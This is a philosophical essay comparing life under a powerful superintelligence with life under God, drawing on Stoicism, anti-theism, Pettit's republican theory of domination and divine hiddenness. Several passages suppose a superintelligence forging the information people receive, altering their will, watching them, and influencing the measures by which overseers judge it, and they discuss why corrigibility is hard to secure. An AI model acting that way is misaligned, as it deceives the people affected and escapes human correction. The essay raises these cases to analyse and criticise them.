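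Modern Stoics disagree about whether they can do without providence. Fisher, in *Providence or Atoms?*, argues that without it Stoic ethics loses much of its coherence and Stoic practices lose much of their power to console. Robertson, in an essay also called *Providence or Atoms?*, replies that the ethics could be justified to atheists and agnostics. According to Philosophy Now's *How To Be A Stoic by Massimo Pigliucci*, the historian A. A. Long opposes separating Stoic ethics from Stoic cosmology.

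The American philosopher Lawrence Becker has made the most thorough attempt to separate them. In *A New Stoicism*, Becker (2017) asks what Stoic ethics would be like today if the school had survived and accepted modern science. In APA Blog's *Why Stoicism Is Being Updated* (2017), he says he was surprised by how little of it would have to change. Stoics could still hold that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness, because virtue is the perfection of a natural human ability to reason and act. He adds that this life is open to everyone "in survivable environments".

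Christopher Gill keeps the Stoic idea of providence but reinterprets it. According to the review of *Learning to Live Naturally* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks providence concerns how well nature has equipped human beings to live good lives and look after one another, not what will happen in the future. He also denies that Stoic ethics was ever based on Stoic physics.

Becker and Gill show that a Stoic can judge how well Ana lives her Tuesday without appealing to Zeus, since she can be honest and brave whoever runs the world. But neither Becker nor Gill gives her a reason to welcome the draining of the marsh. Without providence, she can still refuse to let losing the marsh ruin her, but she can't follow fate cheerfully as Cleanthes did.

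A misaligned superintelligence also fits neither of Marcus's alternatives, providence or atoms, because it has a plan but the plan isn't good. Unlike atoms, it can hear complaints. If there is any chance it would act on them, protesting about the marsh is neither impious nor pointless, and a Stoic could regard it as her duty.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story to describe what he called adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting things because they can't have them. If people who had lost control of their future said that control had never mattered, we would suspect them of doing the same.

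Berlin (1969) makes a similar complaint in *Two Concepts of Liberty* about people who escape frustration by retreating into an "inner citadel" of the self. He compares them to a man who cuts off a wounded leg he can't heal, then trains himself to want nothing he would need the leg for. He points out that if freedom meant having no frustrated desires, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to lose their original wishes.

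The Stoics have a good answer to the comparison with the fox. Elster distinguished changing your desires on purpose from having them change without your noticing, and Stoics do it on purpose. They also don't call the grapes sour. A follower of Chrysippus thinks the grapes are worth picking and jumps for them, but doesn't think his life is a failure if he misses. One way to tell him from the fox is to lower the branch, because he will take the grapes, whereas a fox who really believes they are sour will leave them.

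Some Stoics also adopted the view while they still had power or freedom. Marcus was an emperor. James Stockdale, an American navy pilot whose memoir *Courage under Fire* Becker calls remarkable, read Epictetus before he was shot down over North Vietnam in 1965, so he didn't invent his philosophy to make prison bearable. He spent more than seven years as a prisoner, suffered torture, and credited Epictetus with helping him through it. He is only one man, though, and prisoners whom Stoicism failed are less likely to have written books about it.

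Epictetus is harder to defend. He tells anyone who wants to be free to wish for nothing that depends on others, which sounds a lot like cutting off the leg. The review of Gill's book notes that Epictetus is an atypical Stoic who plays down the difference between preferred and dispreferred things. People under a superintelligence would do better to follow the older Stoicism, which lets them go on wanting their power back and recognise a chance to regain it as worth taking.

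### Could a superintelligence overpower the will?

Stoic acceptance requires less of a higher power than purpose theory or a vow of obedience does. The power need not be good or even keep its promises, as long as it leaves people's minds alone. An indifferent superintelligence might do that without trying, but any superintelligence might also be able to overpower a person's will, which Epictetus thought even Zeus could not do.

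It could start with what people see and hear. The Stoics thought that we can't choose our impressions, only whether to accept them as true. Marcus also believed that a mind takes on the character of its impressions. If the superintelligence supplied most of what Ana knew about the world for thirty years, it could give her only impressions that a careful person would accept. She would never believe anything against her will. Becker hopes that Stoicism can protect people from political manipulation, but he is thinking of leaders who exploit fear, anger and greed. Staying calm helps against such leaders, but it wouldn't help Ana spot a forged bird count.

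The superintelligence might also be able to change her brain directly, perhaps with a drug. Stoic theory doesn't rule this out, because the Stoics thought the soul was physical. Chrysippus even thought that drunkenness or melancholy could destroy a wise person's virtue, though Cleanthes disagreed. Epictetus describes people who still have their reason but have let it become "brutalized", though he blames them for it.

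Perhaps Epictetus meant that not even Zeus could force a choice, because a forced choice isn't really a choice. That may be true, but it wouldn't protect Ana, because a superintelligence could still change her will and then let her choose freely. Epictetus was also confident because he believed Zeus had given people this freedom and meant them to have it. Dickinson College Commentaries finds the same thought in the Handbook, where Epictetus calls the things in our control free "by nature". Ana's superintelligence never gave her a will, and might not mind taking it away.

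A reliably good superintelligence would presumably leave the Stoic's judgement alone. A friendly one might calm her out of kindness, as a family might sedate a dog before fireworks. An indifferent one would interfere only if her objections got in its way, and a hostile one might enjoy making her love what it did to her.

If the marsh had gone and Ana felt entirely at peace with its loss, a Stoic would want to know how she had come to feel that way. She could examine her own judgement, which Epictetus thought was the special power of reason, but she would be using the faculty that the superintelligence might have altered. Her old notebooks might help. If she had written on Tuesday night that she was furious, and on Wednesday couldn't imagine why, she would have some reason to worry, although a night's sleep could also have calmed her.

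## Would an all-powerful overseer make life less meaningful?

Ana might hesitate to write that she was furious if the superintelligence could read her notebook. Believers are used to a God who knows what people think even if they never write it down. In Psalm 139, the speaker says God knows his words before he speaks them. Many believers find this comforting, but some philosophers consider it one reason to hope that God doesn't exist.

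The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997), "I hope there is no God!" and "I don't want the universe to be like that." He guessed that many other people share this "cosmic authority problem", but he didn't explain what would be so bad about a universe with God. In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, Kahane (2011) turned the remark into a position philosophers could debate, called anti-theism, which holds that it would be worse, in some or all respects, if God existed. Pro-theism is the view that it would be better.

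Neither view implies that God does or doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell was an atheist, but he wrote to a religious lover that he was "hungry for your God and blaspheming him". A believer could also wish that God did not exist, though examples are hard to find.

### Worse for whom?

Kraay and Dragos (2013), in *On Preferring God's Non-Existence*, distinguish several claims anti-theists may be making. God's existence might make things worse overall or only in certain respects, and for the whole world or only for some people. For comparison, a new airport can be good for a city but bad for the family under the flight path, and even that family may benefit from cheaper holidays. Kahane thinks God would probably make the world better as a whole, but that some people could still reasonably prefer that God not exist because of the effect on their own lives.

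Anti-theism differs from the argument from evil, which concludes from terrible suffering that a perfectly good God probably doesn't exist. Anti-theists can accept that God would be perfectly good. In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane explains that an all-knowing being can't help knowing everyone's secrets, so God does nothing wrong by knowing them, even though people still can't keep anything private from God.

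The two positions may even conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* describes an argument that atheists who reject God's existence because of pointless suffering ought to be pro-theists, because there would be no pointless suffering if God existed.

Many theists also think that God exists necessarily, which would make a world without God impossible and hard to compare with anything. Kraay, in *The Axiology of Theism*, avoids this problem by comparing ways the world might be for all we know.

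### What people would lose

Kahane thinks privacy is the clearest example of what people would lose. In *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped* (Kahane, 2018), he retells Sartre's story of playing with matches in the bathroom as a boy. Sartre felt God watching him, was outraged at the "indiscretion", and never felt God's presence again. Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, adds that people normally choose what to reveal about themselves and to whom, but could not make that choice with God. God would also know the beliefs people hold without realising it, and so would know them better than they know themselves. Because God is everywhere, nobody would ever be alone.

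People would also understand less of the universe. Finite minds can't fully comprehend an infinite God, and if God performs miracles, the laws of nature can't explain everything that happens. In *Completing the complete understanding argument*, the philosopher Kirk Lougheed defends this as a separate argument for anti-theism.

Kahane thinks the most serious loss would be independence. People would owe God their existence, play a part in a plan they didn't make, and rank far below God morally. He compares this to remaining a child forever. The Catholic writer Peter Kreeft agrees with the comparison but welcomes it, describing people in heaven as "Happy children, fulfilled children, but children". The loss would remain even if God were a very good parent, because most people love their parents and would still hate never to grow up.

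### The Meaningful Life Argument

A life can lose something good and still be meaningful, but Kahane suggests that some people care so much about independence, understanding, privacy and solitude that their lives would have no meaning without them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Bernard Williams, who objected that utilitarianism could require people to give up the projects that make their lives meaningful. Kahane thinks God's existence might be too demanding in the same way.

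A sailor might cross oceans single-handed because she wants to be alone and rely on nobody. If God exists, she has never been alone, and she has depended on God for her existence throughout the voyage.

Penner sets out Kahane's argument in five steps, which in the sailor's case go roughly as follows:

1. If God's existence would keep her from goods that she thinks a meaningful life requires, it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life.
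2. If God's existence would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life, it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.
3. So if God's existence would keep her from those goods, it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.
4. God's existence would keep her from some of those goods.
5. So it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.

Kraay doubts the second step. If God's existence made the sailor's life meaningless but gave her children eternal happiness, he argues, it would seem very selfish of her to wish that God didn't exist. Penner replies that if securing her children's happiness gives her life meaning, then her life isn't meaningless. If it doesn't, he asks whether a perfectly good God would let her life be meaningless so that her children could be happy. Penner leaves open whether Kraay's example works.

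Penner objects that people are often wrong about what would make their lives meaningful. Someone may work for years towards a goal, reach it, and find life emptier than before. The sailor's preference may make sense given what she believes, but that doesn't show that God would take meaning away from her life.

He also doubts the fourth step, because God rules out only complete independence, understanding, privacy and solitude, which people may not need. Everyone depends on their parents at first, and nobody understands the whole universe with or without God. Many believers long to feel God's presence and can't, so solitude is common even among believers. Kahane answers that dependence on God is different in kind. A child may have plenty of freedom and still not be an independent adult. Adults depend on one another too, but as moral equals.

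Lougheed (2017), in *Anti-Theism and the Objective Meaningful Life Argument*, tries to repair the argument by appealing to what really makes a life meaningful rather than what someone thinks makes it meaningful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics who reject this version would have to deny that goods such as independence and privacy can contribute to meaning, which few people want to do. Penner (2017), in *On the Objective Meaningful Life Argument*, replies that the new version does no better than the old one.

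Lougheed's change helps with the worry that the sailor is mistaken, but it leaves open how much independence a meaningful life needs. Most people would agree that having no privacy from other people would badly damage a life, but it is much less obvious that being watched only by God would damage it.

### What God would add

Pro-theists think God would bring goods that matter more than any of these losses. Wrongdoers would face justice, the dead would live again, and nobody would suffer for nothing. Even some atheists find these goods appealing. Colin McGinn was disappointed to lose his faith because he wanted immortality and cosmic justice, although he also found the idea of God's constant gaze "a bit oppressive".

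Kraay and Dragos argue, without working out what privacy is worth, that God's existence couldn't make the world far worse overall. A perfectly good God would permit an evil only to secure a sufficiently important good or prevent a sufficiently serious evil. If losing our privacy is an evil, God must have had such a reason for permitting it. They call this a "philosophical judo move" because the worse anti-theists make the loss sound, the greater the good gained or evil prevented must be.

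Kahane replies that this compares the wrong worlds. Suppose a world with God and people has a value of 10, a world with God but no people has a value of 5, and a world with people but no God has a value of 14. A good God would create people, since 10 is more than 5, and would do nothing wrong by creating them. God couldn't have chosen the world worth 14, because God doesn't exist in it. Parents are in a similar position when they have a child who they know will sometimes be unhappy. They don't wrong the child just because we can imagine a life without unhappiness.

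The numbers are invented, but they are enough to show that the judo move fails. We still have to weigh the goods against the losses, and the balance probably differs from person to person. A mother whose son died of cancer would presumably give up all her privacy to see him again. Kahane limits his confidence about personal anti-theism to people who haven't suffered the worst evils.

### Godlike agents

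In his 2018 chapter, Kahane argues that we can imagine having the benefits of a world with God without the losses. Karma could reward and punish people without a judge, and there could be an afterlife with nobody in charge of it. Even if a world with God would be better than the actual one, eternal happiness with independence would be better still. Believers may reply that only God can offer a relationship with God, but Kahane doesn't find that idea very appealing.

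The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these goods could also come from a being only slightly less powerful, knowledgeable and good than God. A world with such a being but no God would still count as atheist. The being sounds like the reliably good superintelligence people hope for, although even a superintelligence might not be able to raise the dead.

Lougheed has also discussed atheist worlds in which very powerful, godlike agents supply the goods that pro-theists want, and argues that it is hard to keep the benefits without the harms. Justice is an example. To punish every murderer and no innocent people, a superintelligence would have to know what everyone did, even at home, and what they intended, since intent distinguishes murder from accident. It would also need enough power to arrest anyone, including the president. Karma avoids this difficulty because nobody runs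 it, but a superintelligence would be an agent with its own goals.

Smaller benefits might require less surveillance. A superintelligence that only cured diseases would need to see people's medical records, but not their diaries.

### Which complaints apply to a superintelligence?

The complaint about privacy requires only that the overseer know a great deal. A superintelligence wouldn't have to be all-knowing to read Ana's notebook, listen to her conversations and work out most of the rest. But unlike God, it would have to find things out, so it could choose not to, and Ana could blame it for snooping. The sailor might really be alone in the middle of the Pacific, though she could never be sure that nothing was tracking her boat.

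How much it mattered to people that a superintelligence was watching them might depend on why it was watching. Sartre minded God's gaze because it judged him, whereas most people don't mind a cat seeing them in the bathroom. An indifferent superintelligence might take no more interest in them than the cat does, but it could remember what it saw and use it years later.

Most of the complaint about losing independence applies to any overseer with enough power. If Ana depends on the superintelligence for her food and has a part in its plan, her life is not fully her own, however well it treats her. But the complaint against God also assumes that God created people and is morally superior to them. Ana doesn't owe her existence to a machine that human beings built. Its greater intelligence doesn't obviously give it a higher moral rank either, just as being better at chess doesn't give a person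 one. Kahane thinks that some servility towards God would be appropriate if God existed, which is part of what he dislikes about the idea. A slave is the moral equal of even a kind master, and Ana would likewise have no such reason to be servile towards a superintelligence.

The complaint about understanding changes the most when the overseer is a superintelligence rather than God. A superintelligence would perform no miracles, and it might explain a good deal of physics to anyone who asked. But it might itself be too complicated for people to understand, and a scientist who had wanted to make the discoveries herself might find little comfort in a clear explanation.

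Several of the pro-theists' answers depend on God's perfect goodness. Penner says that people have nothing to fear from being fully known by a perfectly good God, and that it would be a remarkable good for God to know the worst about them and love them anyway. He also suggests that people with limited and biased ideas about how to live might do well to be subordinate to such a being. Kraay and Dragos's argument and the hope of final justice also depend on God's goodness.

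These answers would at best apply to a reliably good superintelligence. A friendly one might usually keep Ana's secrets but use them against her when its own aims required that. Being fully known by a hostile one would be terrible. Kraay mentions a being just like God except perfectly bad, and thinks it very plausible that God would be better in various ways.

Penner's point about degree doesn't depend on the overseer being good. If ordinary amounts of independence and privacy are enough for a meaningful life, an indifferent superintelligence might leave people with enough of both because it had no interest in how they spent their days. A widow who sings in the choir and visits the sick might hardly notice the difference. The sailor would probably find life under it much harder, because she went to sea to get away from anyone who could help her.

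## Is it unjust to live in the power of a good master?

The lone sailor may dislike depending on God without thinking that God has wronged her. Some philosophers go further and argue that holding complete power over someone is unjust even if the holder is kind and never uses it. Their usual example is slavery. A slave whose gentle master lets him come and go is better off than one whose master beats him, but he is still a slave. If freedom only meant that nobody was interfering with you, he would be free for as long as his master left him alone.

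### What counts as domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to explain what this slave lacks. He belongs to the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, and defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), an article that applies his ideas to AI, quotes his three-part definition.

One person dominates another to the extent that they have "the capacity to interfere", even if they don't use it. Pettit compares the slave to a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it pleases, but only because the rider allows it.

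To dominate someone, in Pettit's view, a person must also be able to interfere "with impunity and at will", which means that nothing forces them to take account of the other person's interests as that person sees them. A tax office can take your money, but you can challenge the bill in court and help vote out the government that set the tax, so Pettit doesn't think a well-run democracy dominates its citizens. He does think well-meant interference can be domination, as when a man overrules his wife for her own good and so follows his own will rather than hers.

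Finally, the power must extend to "certain choices that the other is in a position to make", so domination comes in degrees. An employer who can sack people on a whim dominates them at work but can't tell them whom to marry.

Pettit also suggests an everyday "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. A tenant who feels she must laugh at her landlord's jokes probably fails it. He later added a "tough-luck test", which a public decision passes if the people who lose can put it down to bad luck rather than to a power that is against them. If a council gave Ana a fair hearing and then voted to drain her marsh, she could call it tough luck, but she can't be so sure of that when the superintelligence drains it.

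### Kind owners

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that if a superintelligence kept us as pets, as Minsky suggested it might if we were lucky, we would be slaves. He considers several ways a superintelligence might be kind and concludes that none would be enough to change this.

A superintelligence might interfere only for people's own good, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might also ask people what they want and listen to the answer. Sparrow replies that a government must also be "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to stop if it can't convince its citizens. It ultimately stops because they could overthrow it, and people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow admits that a superintelligence that never wanted to harm anyone would stretch our ideas about freedom to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree, because it could harm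 them if it ever wanted to.

Only a machine that *could not* act against human interests would satisfy him. He doubts anyone could build one, and thinks permanently fixing its desires would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to differ from their own.

Sparrow expects people to pander to even a friendly superintelligence, as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them. Ana might start adding a compliment to each morning's bird count. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should question whether to research AI at all, instead of trying to make it friendly. He accepts that people might have good reason to become a machine's pets in some circumstances, but says they should see that prospect as a threat, not a promise.

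Better institutions might not help. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares a superintelligent ruler with a central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, and can change its mandate. A superintelligence might understand the measures of its success better than anyone checking them, and could influence the results. Nobody could hold it to its mandate. Rost thinks Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that philosophers need new theory for cases where that assumption fails.

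Sparrow's standard may be too strict, though. In any democracy, a large enough majority could strip a minority of its rights, and the minority couldn't overthrow that majority. Courts help only while enough people respect them. If depending on other people's continued goodwill is enough for domination, hardly anyone has ever been free. A republican can answer that millions of people would have to turn on the minority together, whereas a single ruler only has to change its mind. That difference is important, but it is partly a difference in how likely the harm is, and Sparrow's argument was supposed to work however unlikely the harm.

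### Is God a master too?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the machine's place. We should want to be free, so we shouldn't want anything to dominate us. God could interfere in our choices, and we would have no control over that interference. So we shouldn't want God to exist, which is a form of anti-theism. Anyone who wants God to exist has to reject one of these steps or find a relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence.

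Luck finds no such difference. God is perfectly good, but Sparrow has said that a good dictator is still a dictator. God might consult people before doing something drastic, such as flooding the world, but they still couldn't look God in the eye as equals or remove God from power if they disliked the result.

Luck also considers Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine that couldn't want to harm people would be an agent. God can't want anything immoral, and most philosophers still count God as an agent, so perhaps such a machine could be one too. However, a being that can't do wrong might still act against people's interests, because those interests sometimes conflict with what is right. God may therefore not meet Sparrow's standard for leaving people free.

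Luck imagines two futures in which people use technology from a friendly superintelligence to live in extreme luxury. They become so afraid of losing it that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though people in it are dominated.

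Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while something could still stop us for the right reasons. Parents have a similar kind of power. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose care and intimacy if their parents didn't have any power to dominate them. The right kind of dominator would know when to leave people alone. It would stop a father from burning his child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be like this.

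The example of the aliens shows that someone should be able to stop people from committing genocide, but not that this should be someone whom nobody else can stop. The police can stop a murderer, and courts can stop the police. Luck could reply that in a world with one superintelligence, nobody else would be strong enough. Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could keep a state free of domination, though Luck notes that Pettit may not have meant it literally.

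### The foundling and the Morlocks

Luck expects many readers to resist the conclusion that we shouldn't want God to exist. In *Divine domination*, Alimi (2025) makes a harsher claim, that God's relationship with human beings is unjust because God dominates them and domination is unjust. He begins with Job's complaint that he can't get a fair trial because his accuser is also his judge. Alimi presents the argument as a problem for classical theists to solve, not as a disproof of God.

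God easily fits Pettit's definition. Slaves have sometimes escaped domination by rebelling, as in Haiti, or by running away, as many did in the United States, but nobody can overthrow God or flee to a place where God isn't. Alimi also points out that believers often call themselves God's slaves, as in the Arabic name Abdullah and the Hebrew name Obadiah.

Believers also call themselves God's children, and parents have great power over young children for their benefit. Alimi replies with the case of a slave owner in the American South who finds an abandoned black child in the woods, takes her home as his slave and treats her gently. Any other owner would be crueller, and if he freed her, one of them might capture her. This may be the best life she could hope for, but her slavery is still unjust. Alimi thinks that ordinary parents can avoid dominating their children because laws and customs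 limit their power. Without such limits, he says, having a child would be morally tragic even if it were right on balance, and he thinks the same is true of God's creation of human beings.

The foundling's case may show less than Alimi thinks. If a couple had found her far from any court and brought her up as their daughter, they would have had as much power over her as the slave owner had. On Alimi's view, this relationship would be unjust too, but many people would say the couple did her no wrong. If they are right, much of the injustice of slavery must come from something besides power, such as the owner's claim that she is his property.

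Another reply is that a perfectly good God could never mistreat anyone, so people run no risk. Alimi answers that someone can love you and still act against your interests. If Diane forcibly takes something that her weaker brother Jack also needs, a father who loves them both may take it from her and give it to him. Theologians often similarly say that God allows suffering for a greater good or for reasons we can't understand. The better these explanations are, the less confident anyone can be that God will protect their interests. A believer who is certain that God is just also can't protest in good conscience, which removes one way of resisting.

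But the father hasn't wronged Diane. If God overrides people's interests only when doing so is fair, they may lose a great deal without suffering an injustice. Alimi could say that being in God's power is already unjust, however fairly God uses that power, but Diane's case doesn't support that claim.

Alimi argues that even if God is far above human beings, he may not treat them as scientists treat laboratory rats. His example is the Eloi and the Morlocks, two species descended from humans in H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*. He imagines the Eloi as noble and intelligent, and the Morlocks as vicious and stupid but able to complain when someone mistreats them. It would still be wrong for the Eloi to enslave the Morlocks. This seems right, and it also applies to a superintelligence.

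Alimi suggests that a solution would require God to give people some power to block his interference. Believers would have to explain who holds this power, how it works, and how God could remain all-powerful. Alimi doesn't say whether this is possible. Some believers share his worry. *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a conference paper, describes a strand of thought in Calvin's tradition that tries to remove domination from theology.

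### A parent's right to command

If God had a right to command people, his rule might look less like a slave owner's. Hadsell asks where such a right could come from in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*. Power isn't enough, since a bully can make a boy hand over his lunch money without having any right to it. Wisdom isn't enough either, since a personal trainer might know exactly how to transform your life but can't order you to exercise until you sign up.

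Hadsell thinks God has authority because he is our parent. Anyone who causes a person to exist owes that person a relationship, unless there is a good reason not to have one. God caused everyone to exist, but he is holy and people aren't, so he must make them holy before they can have a close relationship with him. If he simply changed their characters, he would violate their dignity or fail to form them properly. So he has to teach them, and for that he needs the right to give commands.

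On this view, God's authority doesn't depend on consent. A rebel who wants nothing to do with God is like a disobedient child, and Hadsell thinks the rebel longs for God deep down. But God's authority covers only commands that help make people holy, so God could never have the right to command something vile.

Swan, in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, replies that most of us are no longer children. Parents can warn a grown-up daughter about a disastrous investment, but they can't order her to be home by nine. The rebel may be foolish, but an adult is still entitled to make foolish decisions. Swan thinks people come under God's authority by agreeing to a covenant. At Mount Sinai, the Israelites accepted the terms Moses brought them from God, and later generations renewed the agreement. Neighbouring peoples hadn't agreed to it, so they didn't have to follow Israel's dietary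 laws.

Swan is more convincing about adults. Hadsell's claim about the rebel's heart of hearts would also be convenient for any ruler to believe about people who disagreed. But Swan's covenant explains only who may give commands. An Israelite who rejected the covenant would still have been in God's power, so Alimi's problem would remain.

Hadsell's argument can't justify a superintelligence's authority over people, because the superintelligence didn't create them. A covenant might justify it, but only if people who depended on the machine for food could safely refuse the covenant.

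### Goodness by nature and goodness by training

Classical theists believe that God is good by nature and therefore cannot become cruel. Such a God still dominates people by Pettit's definition, since they cannot stop him, but they have much less to fear. We want courts of appeal mainly because judges make mistakes and take bribes, and we would have much less reason to appeal if a judge could do neither.

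People might still object to having no say under a perfectly good God. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) compares domination with subordination, which involves having another individual as one's master. Subordination seems to describe this remaining complaint better than domination does. People can reasonably mind the loss of status, but comparing it with slavery makes it sound worse than it is.

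A superintelligence's goodness would depend on its training, so people who trusted it might be wrong and would then have no way to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to worry about domination even by a machine that has always been kind. A check on its power might save people if it turned out to be bad, and would do little harm if it was good, since people would only occasionally block something useful.

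Luck's future with the aliens is a warning against giving people a veto over everything. But people could be able to veto what the superintelligence does to them, and not what it stops them from doing to others. Ana and her neighbours could then save their marsh, but they couldn't insist on being allowed to attack the next village.

AI researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown, which is close to what Alimi asks of God. Rost explains why this is hard. If the machine accepts correction willingly, people still depend on its goodwill. If its builders rely on constraints it can't get around, they need a method that nobody has shown to work on a superintelligence. And a machine that isn't capable enough to get around them would barely count as a superintelligence.

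Even an aligned AI could leave most people with a master. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI that could dominate humanity but pursued human goals would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and that probably no human can be trusted with that much. Ana might then depend on a company's directors instead of a machine.

She would also be right to blame the people who built a superintelligence that nobody could control, even if it treated her well. They chose to put her in its power. An indifferent superintelligence might feel to her like a volcano that hadn't erupted yet, but nobody made the volcano, and on most accounts it can't dominate anyone because it has no will.

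An unjust relationship doesn't make a life meaningless. Slaves have loved their families and developed great virtue, and Epictetus became a philosopher. But Sparrow points out that it is hard to make plans while worrying about how someone more powerful will respond, and many things that give life meaning take years. Ana might hesitate to plant pear trees that won't bear fruit for a decade. A monk doesn't know whether he will live to pick his pears either, but he can say "God willing" and plant them, because he trusts the God who might stop him. Ana could say "if the superintelligence is willing", but that would only remind her that it might have other plans for the orchard.

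## Could a supreme power leave room for human effort by holding back?

Ana would plant her pear trees more readily if she could count on the superintelligence to leave the orchard alone. Some Jewish and Christian thinkers similarly believe that God could manage every detail of human life but holds back so that people can act for themselves.

### A cage for a pet

The British philosopher John Hick gave the best-known explanation of why God would hold back. In *Extract 1* (Hick, 2012), a passage from his 1963 book *Philosophy of Religion*, he says that people who find the world too harsh for a good God to have made are thinking of God as a man building a cage for a pet, who would naturally make it as comfortable as he could. Hick instead follows Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, in holding that God made people unfinished and that they become good by making their own choices in the face of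 real difficulties. Hick calls this process "soul-making".

To show why the difficulties have to be real, Hick imagines a world where nobody can come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, and a climber who falls floats to the ground. Nature would have to work differently in each case, so nobody could learn its laws. Nobody could be brave or generous either, because no one would be in danger or in need.

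Hick also thinks God has to stay hidden. He suggests, in a passage quoted in Peped's *Extract* (2020), that God keeps far enough away to allow "a certain margin of creaturely independence". He calls this "epistemic distance", a distance in what people know. The world looks as though God might or might not exist, so believing in God takes effort. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* adds that believers can never relax that effort.

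One objection is that suffering often makes people worse. RE:quest's *The Vale of Soul making* (2022), a resource for schools, notes that some people become less kind and compassionate when they suffer. A man who nurses his wife through dementia may become gentler or bitter, and a baby who dies of malaria has no time to grow from the suffering. Hick's answer depends on life after death. He says in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* that Christians can't justify God without it, and he allows that soul-making may continue after death. According to RE:quest, he concluded that everyone eventually reaches heaven, because otherwise he couldn't justify the suffering.

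This answer weakens his theory. If the baby can develop a good character in the next life without malaria, it is hard to see why anyone needs malaria in this one. Hick also compares our world mainly with a perfectly safe one, although there are many possibilities in between. He says a world without our particular dangers would need others instead, but he doesn't show that it would need so many, since people could still be brave in a world with cliffs but no malaria.

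### Would an obvious God coerce people?

The American philosopher Michael Murray thinks God hides to avoid coercing people. If a mugger sticks a gun in your back and demands your money, the only reasonable thing to do is hand it over. Murray thinks many people would be in the same position if they were powerfully aware of a God who rewards good behaviour with eternal bliss and punishes bad behaviour with hell. They would behave well, but Murray thinks they wouldn't be responsible for the characters they developed, because they wouldn't have chosen freely between good and evil (Lovering, 2004, *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*).

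According to a Biblical eLearning lecture, Murray thinks a threat compels people more if the harm is great and feels close, and less if they care little about their own well-being. God could hardly make hell a minor harm or rely on everyone being reckless, so Murray proposes that God makes the threat feel less close by staying hidden. Similarly, a smoker may know the statistics and keep smoking, but quit when she sees a shadow on her own X-ray.

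The Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg replies that firm believers often do wrong. The apostle Paul had little doubt that God existed and still complained that he kept sinning. *Of Providence and Puppet Shows* (Paytas, 2019) accepts this reply but finds a better argument in Kant. Kant thought that if God and eternity were always before our eyes, people would do the right thing mostly out of fear, like figures in a puppet show.

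On Paytas's reading of Kant, people who could see God might still do wrong, but they could never regard doing right as a real sacrifice, because they would expect God to make up for whatever they lost. Kant imagines a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man doesn't know whether he would refuse, but he realises that he could, and so discovers that he is free. If he could see God, he would also know that refusing was the safer choice in the long run.

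Lovering objects that hiding does moral harm too. Some people sincerely conclude that God doesn't exist and that without God nothing is right or wrong. They then never choose anything because it is right, so they can't develop the kind of character Murray values. This may affect few people, since most atheists do believe in right and wrong, but Murray likewise claims only that an obvious God would coerce *some* people. He also concedes in his chapter of *Divine Hiddenness* (2001) that God's hiddenness seems to lead a number of people to reject God, which traditional theists consider a great evil.

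### Schellenberg's argument from hiddenness

Philosophers use "divine hiddenness" for the fact that God's existence, if God exists, is not obvious to everyone. Schellenberg thinks it shows there is no God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God*, his argument starts from the premise that a perfect God would love everyone perfectly. Someone who loves you perfectly is always open to a relationship with you, and so never does anything that puts one out of your reach. But you can't have a conscious relationship with someone you don't believe exists, and you can't make yourself believe just by trying. So if God existed, everyone capable of such a relationship would believe in God, except those who had shut God out. Yet many people who haven't shut God out don't believe. Schellenberg's examples include people who have lost their faith and would love to have it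 back, and prehistoric hunter-gatherers.

One reply is that people can have a relationship with God without being sure that God exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence* describes two prisoners who tap on the wall between their cells. Each might be imagining the other, but they still seem to have a relationship. The example may explain how people who doubt but still pray can have a relationship with God, but it helps less with the hunter-gatherers, who had no idea that there was anyone to pray to.

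In other replies, God might hide for the sake of some good, such as the moral freedom that Murray and Hick describe. Schellenberg answers that a relationship with God would be the greatest good people could have, so God wouldn't sacrifice it for a smaller one. He adds on OUPblog that God can also hide from people who already have that relationship. Many believers go through long periods when God seems absent, and some say they grew because of it. If so, God could get the benefits of hiding without leaving anyone unsure whether God exists, just as a father can let his daughter struggle with her homework without hiding his existence from her.

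Stephen Maitzen, who doubts that the idea of an ultimate purpose makes sense, argues that the uneven spread of belief across countries counts against the claim that God hides to avoid coercing people. About 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in God, compared with at most 5% in Thailand. If the claim were true, Thais would apparently have to be far easier to coerce than Saudis, which is hard to believe.

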